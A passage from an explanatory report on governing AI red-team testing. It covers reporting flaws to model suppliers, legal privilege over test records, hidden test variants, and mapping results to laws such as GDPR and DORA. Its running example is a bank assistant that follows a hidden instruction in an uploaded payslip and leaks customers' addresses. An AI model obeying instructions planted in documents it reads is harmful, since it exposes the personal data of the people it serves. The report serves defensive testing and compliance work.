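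The supplier needs the whole attack, because its model may still follow the hidden instruction in other companies' systems. The developers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted said they need the model, its version, how the user accessed it and the user's location, but most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name. FLARE-AI can send one report to several developers and coordinating bodies. It doesn't store reports centrally, where a large collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. It isn't designed for reports to regulators, so the bank would have to file any legally required report separately.

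Keeping the method secret as well as the attacks causes a different problem, because customers cannot interpret the results. The White House said on August 3 that it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it did not disclose the document or the metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The government later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with a non-profit organisation that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. There may be good security reasons for withholding some of this material. But if a supplier told the bank that its model had done well under the framework, the bank could not know what that meant.

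A separate test is needed when someone must rely on a result but is not allowed to see the attacks behind it. A large customer of the bank, for example, could hire its own tester, who would attack the assistant under a confidentiality agreement and report only the method and the conclusion.

### Candour and legal exposure

Engineers work best from blunt records. A note that "the assistant leaks addresses and we have known since spring" helps them get a repair approved, but it would also help a customer who sued the bank. Lawyers may therefore want testers to write less, or want the whole exercise covered by legal privilege, which lets an organisation keep certain communications with its lawyers out of court.

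Legal privilege is poorly suited to a record that three departments share. According to IAPP's *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, a US court would probably ask whether the organisation ran the test for a legal or a business purpose, and whether it lost the protection by giving the results to outsiders or circulating them too widely among its own staff. The payslip test has an obvious business purpose, and its record is useful because many people read it.

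Court decisions so far give the bank little reason to expect that privilege would protect its test results. HaystackID's *Lessons from the OpenAI Litigation on Safeguarding Privileged Information* reports that a court rejected a claim of privilege over a spreadsheet of prompts and outputs. In another case, described in an article on Mondaq, a court did protect unused prompts and test results, but people preparing to sue OpenAI had run those tests to assess their claims. That is very different from a company's routine testing of its own product.

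In an example from ITLawCo, one team evaluates the model's general performance, and lawyers oversee separate tests on matters such as copyright, privacy and bias. Having lawyers oversee tests makes sense when the bank needs legal advice about a particular dispute, such as a customer's claim that the assistant exposed her address. It would be a mistake for routine security testing, because limiting who may read the results could keep them from the engineers who have to fix the flaws. Privilege also generally protects communications, not the underlying facts, so the bank would still have to answer questions about whether the assistant leaked information.

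It is better to keep the shared record factual and put legal opinions in a separate document. A tester can report "six failures in 50 runs on this build", which is accurate and useful to everyone, but isn't qualified to conclude that the failures are "a clear breach of the GDPR". The bank also protects itself by acting on what it finds, since a record of a known leak that nobody owned or fixed is far more damaging than a record of one that engineers closed within a week.

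Legislators can make companies less afraid to record the flaws they find. Under the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, a company can't be held liable for breaking the state's AI law if it discovers the violation through testing, including red teaming. The clause itself doesn't require the company to have fixed the violation. However, it covers only uses that this law bans, such as systems built to encourage self-harm or to discriminate intentionally. It wouldn't help the bank with the payslip, because the law doesn't ban leaking customers' addresses. Companies need to keep honest records in any case, because the state's attorney general can respond to a complaint by demanding a system's performance metrics and known limitations.

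### Tests that engineers have already seen

The 50 clean runs are enough for the engineers, but they are weak evidence for an auditor who wants to know how the assistant handles hidden instructions in general, because the engineers had already seen the payslip when they designed their repair. According to Marks, NIST's draft cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good one once people make it a target. A release gate makes a test such a target.

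The main remedy is for the bank to keep some test variants hidden from the engineers. These can include bank statements, letters and payslips in other layouts, with instructions that ask for phone numbers or account details. The engineers work with the open cases, and compliance staff rely on the result from the hidden ones. The bank needs this separate test whenever someone who didn't build the assistant has to trust the result.

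NIST applies the same idea to whole models. In July, it launched a programme that evaluates them on data their developers have not seen, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports. The programme starts with large models that process both images and text. Hidden questions prevent a developer from preparing for the test, but they don't make it relevant to a particular use, and a high score would provide no evidence about the bank's search function.

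Independent evidence also requires somebody else to repeat the measurement, which seldom happens. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks in their collection had results from only one party. In 52% of the 181 groups of results that came from more than one organisation, the results differed by more than the project's 5% threshold. Some of those differences probably come from different settings or from chance, which the threshold doesn't account for. The bank should still expect an outside tester to get a different figure from its own, and the two can use the shared record to work out why.

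### One result, many requirements

Companies that answer to several regulators want to test once and use the result everywhere. To do this, they often use a crosswalk, a table that links each internal control to the matching provisions in laws and standards. The bank could link the payslip test to at least five such provisions.

| Requirement | What the record supports | What the bank still has to prove |
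|---|---|---|
| ETSI's duty to test before deployment | The bank tested uploads before switching them on | Its tests covered the rest of the assistant |
| DORA's testing programme | The bank ranked a problem, repaired it and checked the repair | The testers were independent, and the bank tests every critical system each year |
| GDPR's duty to protect personal data | The bank tested one protection and improved it | Its protections as a whole suit the risk |
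| ISO/IEC 42001's management system | The process worked for one finding | The process works for ordinary findings too |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Nothing yet, because the assistant is probably not high-risk | Its security is "appropriate", if the bank starts using it to judge loans |

The crosswalk saves work because staff collect the evidence once and can see which provisions have none. But a link in it means only that a test and a requirement concern the same subject, not that the result is good enough to meet the requirement. The right-hand column of the table is different in every row.

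Careful crosswalks show how strong each link is. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) maps its own controls to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations, and labels every link. One governance provision is a "subset of" a control, meaning the control covers all of it, and that link scores 10. The same provision only "intersects with" two other controls, and those links score 8 each.

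Partial overlaps can mislead when people chain them together. Suppose the payslip test supports a control called "protect customer data", and that control overlaps with a legal duty to delete old files. The test covers a part of the control unrelated to deletion, but a program that followed the links would list it as evidence for the duty, and a manager might count that duty as met.

*UGAF-ITS* (2026), a framework that combines several sets of AI rules for transport systems, distinguishes three levels of evidence for such a mapping. A program can check that no link is broken or missing. The mapping's designers can check that it stays stable when the system is set up differently. Only independent experts, real audits or use in a working organisation can show whether the links are correct. *UGAF-ITS* reports results only for the first two levels, and warns that a stable mapping doesn't show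 that an organisation would satisfy an auditor.

Software can at least make the judgements consistent. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) sorts different kinds of evidence under a common set of control numbers and scores each control on a four-level scale. Fixed rules then rate how feasible each known type of attack is and how much damage it could do. The same evidence always produces the same rating, and a reader can trace each rating back to its evidence. Huang and colleagues tried the method on five open-source projects. The method would help the bank explain its ratings to an auditor, but if a rule gives too much credit for a weak test, it will repeat that error every time.

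The bank should therefore use the crosswalk as an index and write a short argument for each requirement that matters. For the GDPR, it would explain which data the assistant can reach, which protections are in place, what the tests showed about each protection and why the remaining risk is acceptable. The payslip would be one piece of evidence among several. Compliance staff would write the argument, but a security tester should check that the results support its claims.

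These arguments also go out of date. NIST's outline ties the results of an evaluation to the time it took place, and a mathematical proof that NIST (2026) announced in June supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI security. If the bank's supplier replaces the model, every requirement linked to the payslip test immediately loses part of its support. Because the record names the version, the bank can list the affected requirements within minutes, then rerun the test once for all of them and review each argument separately.
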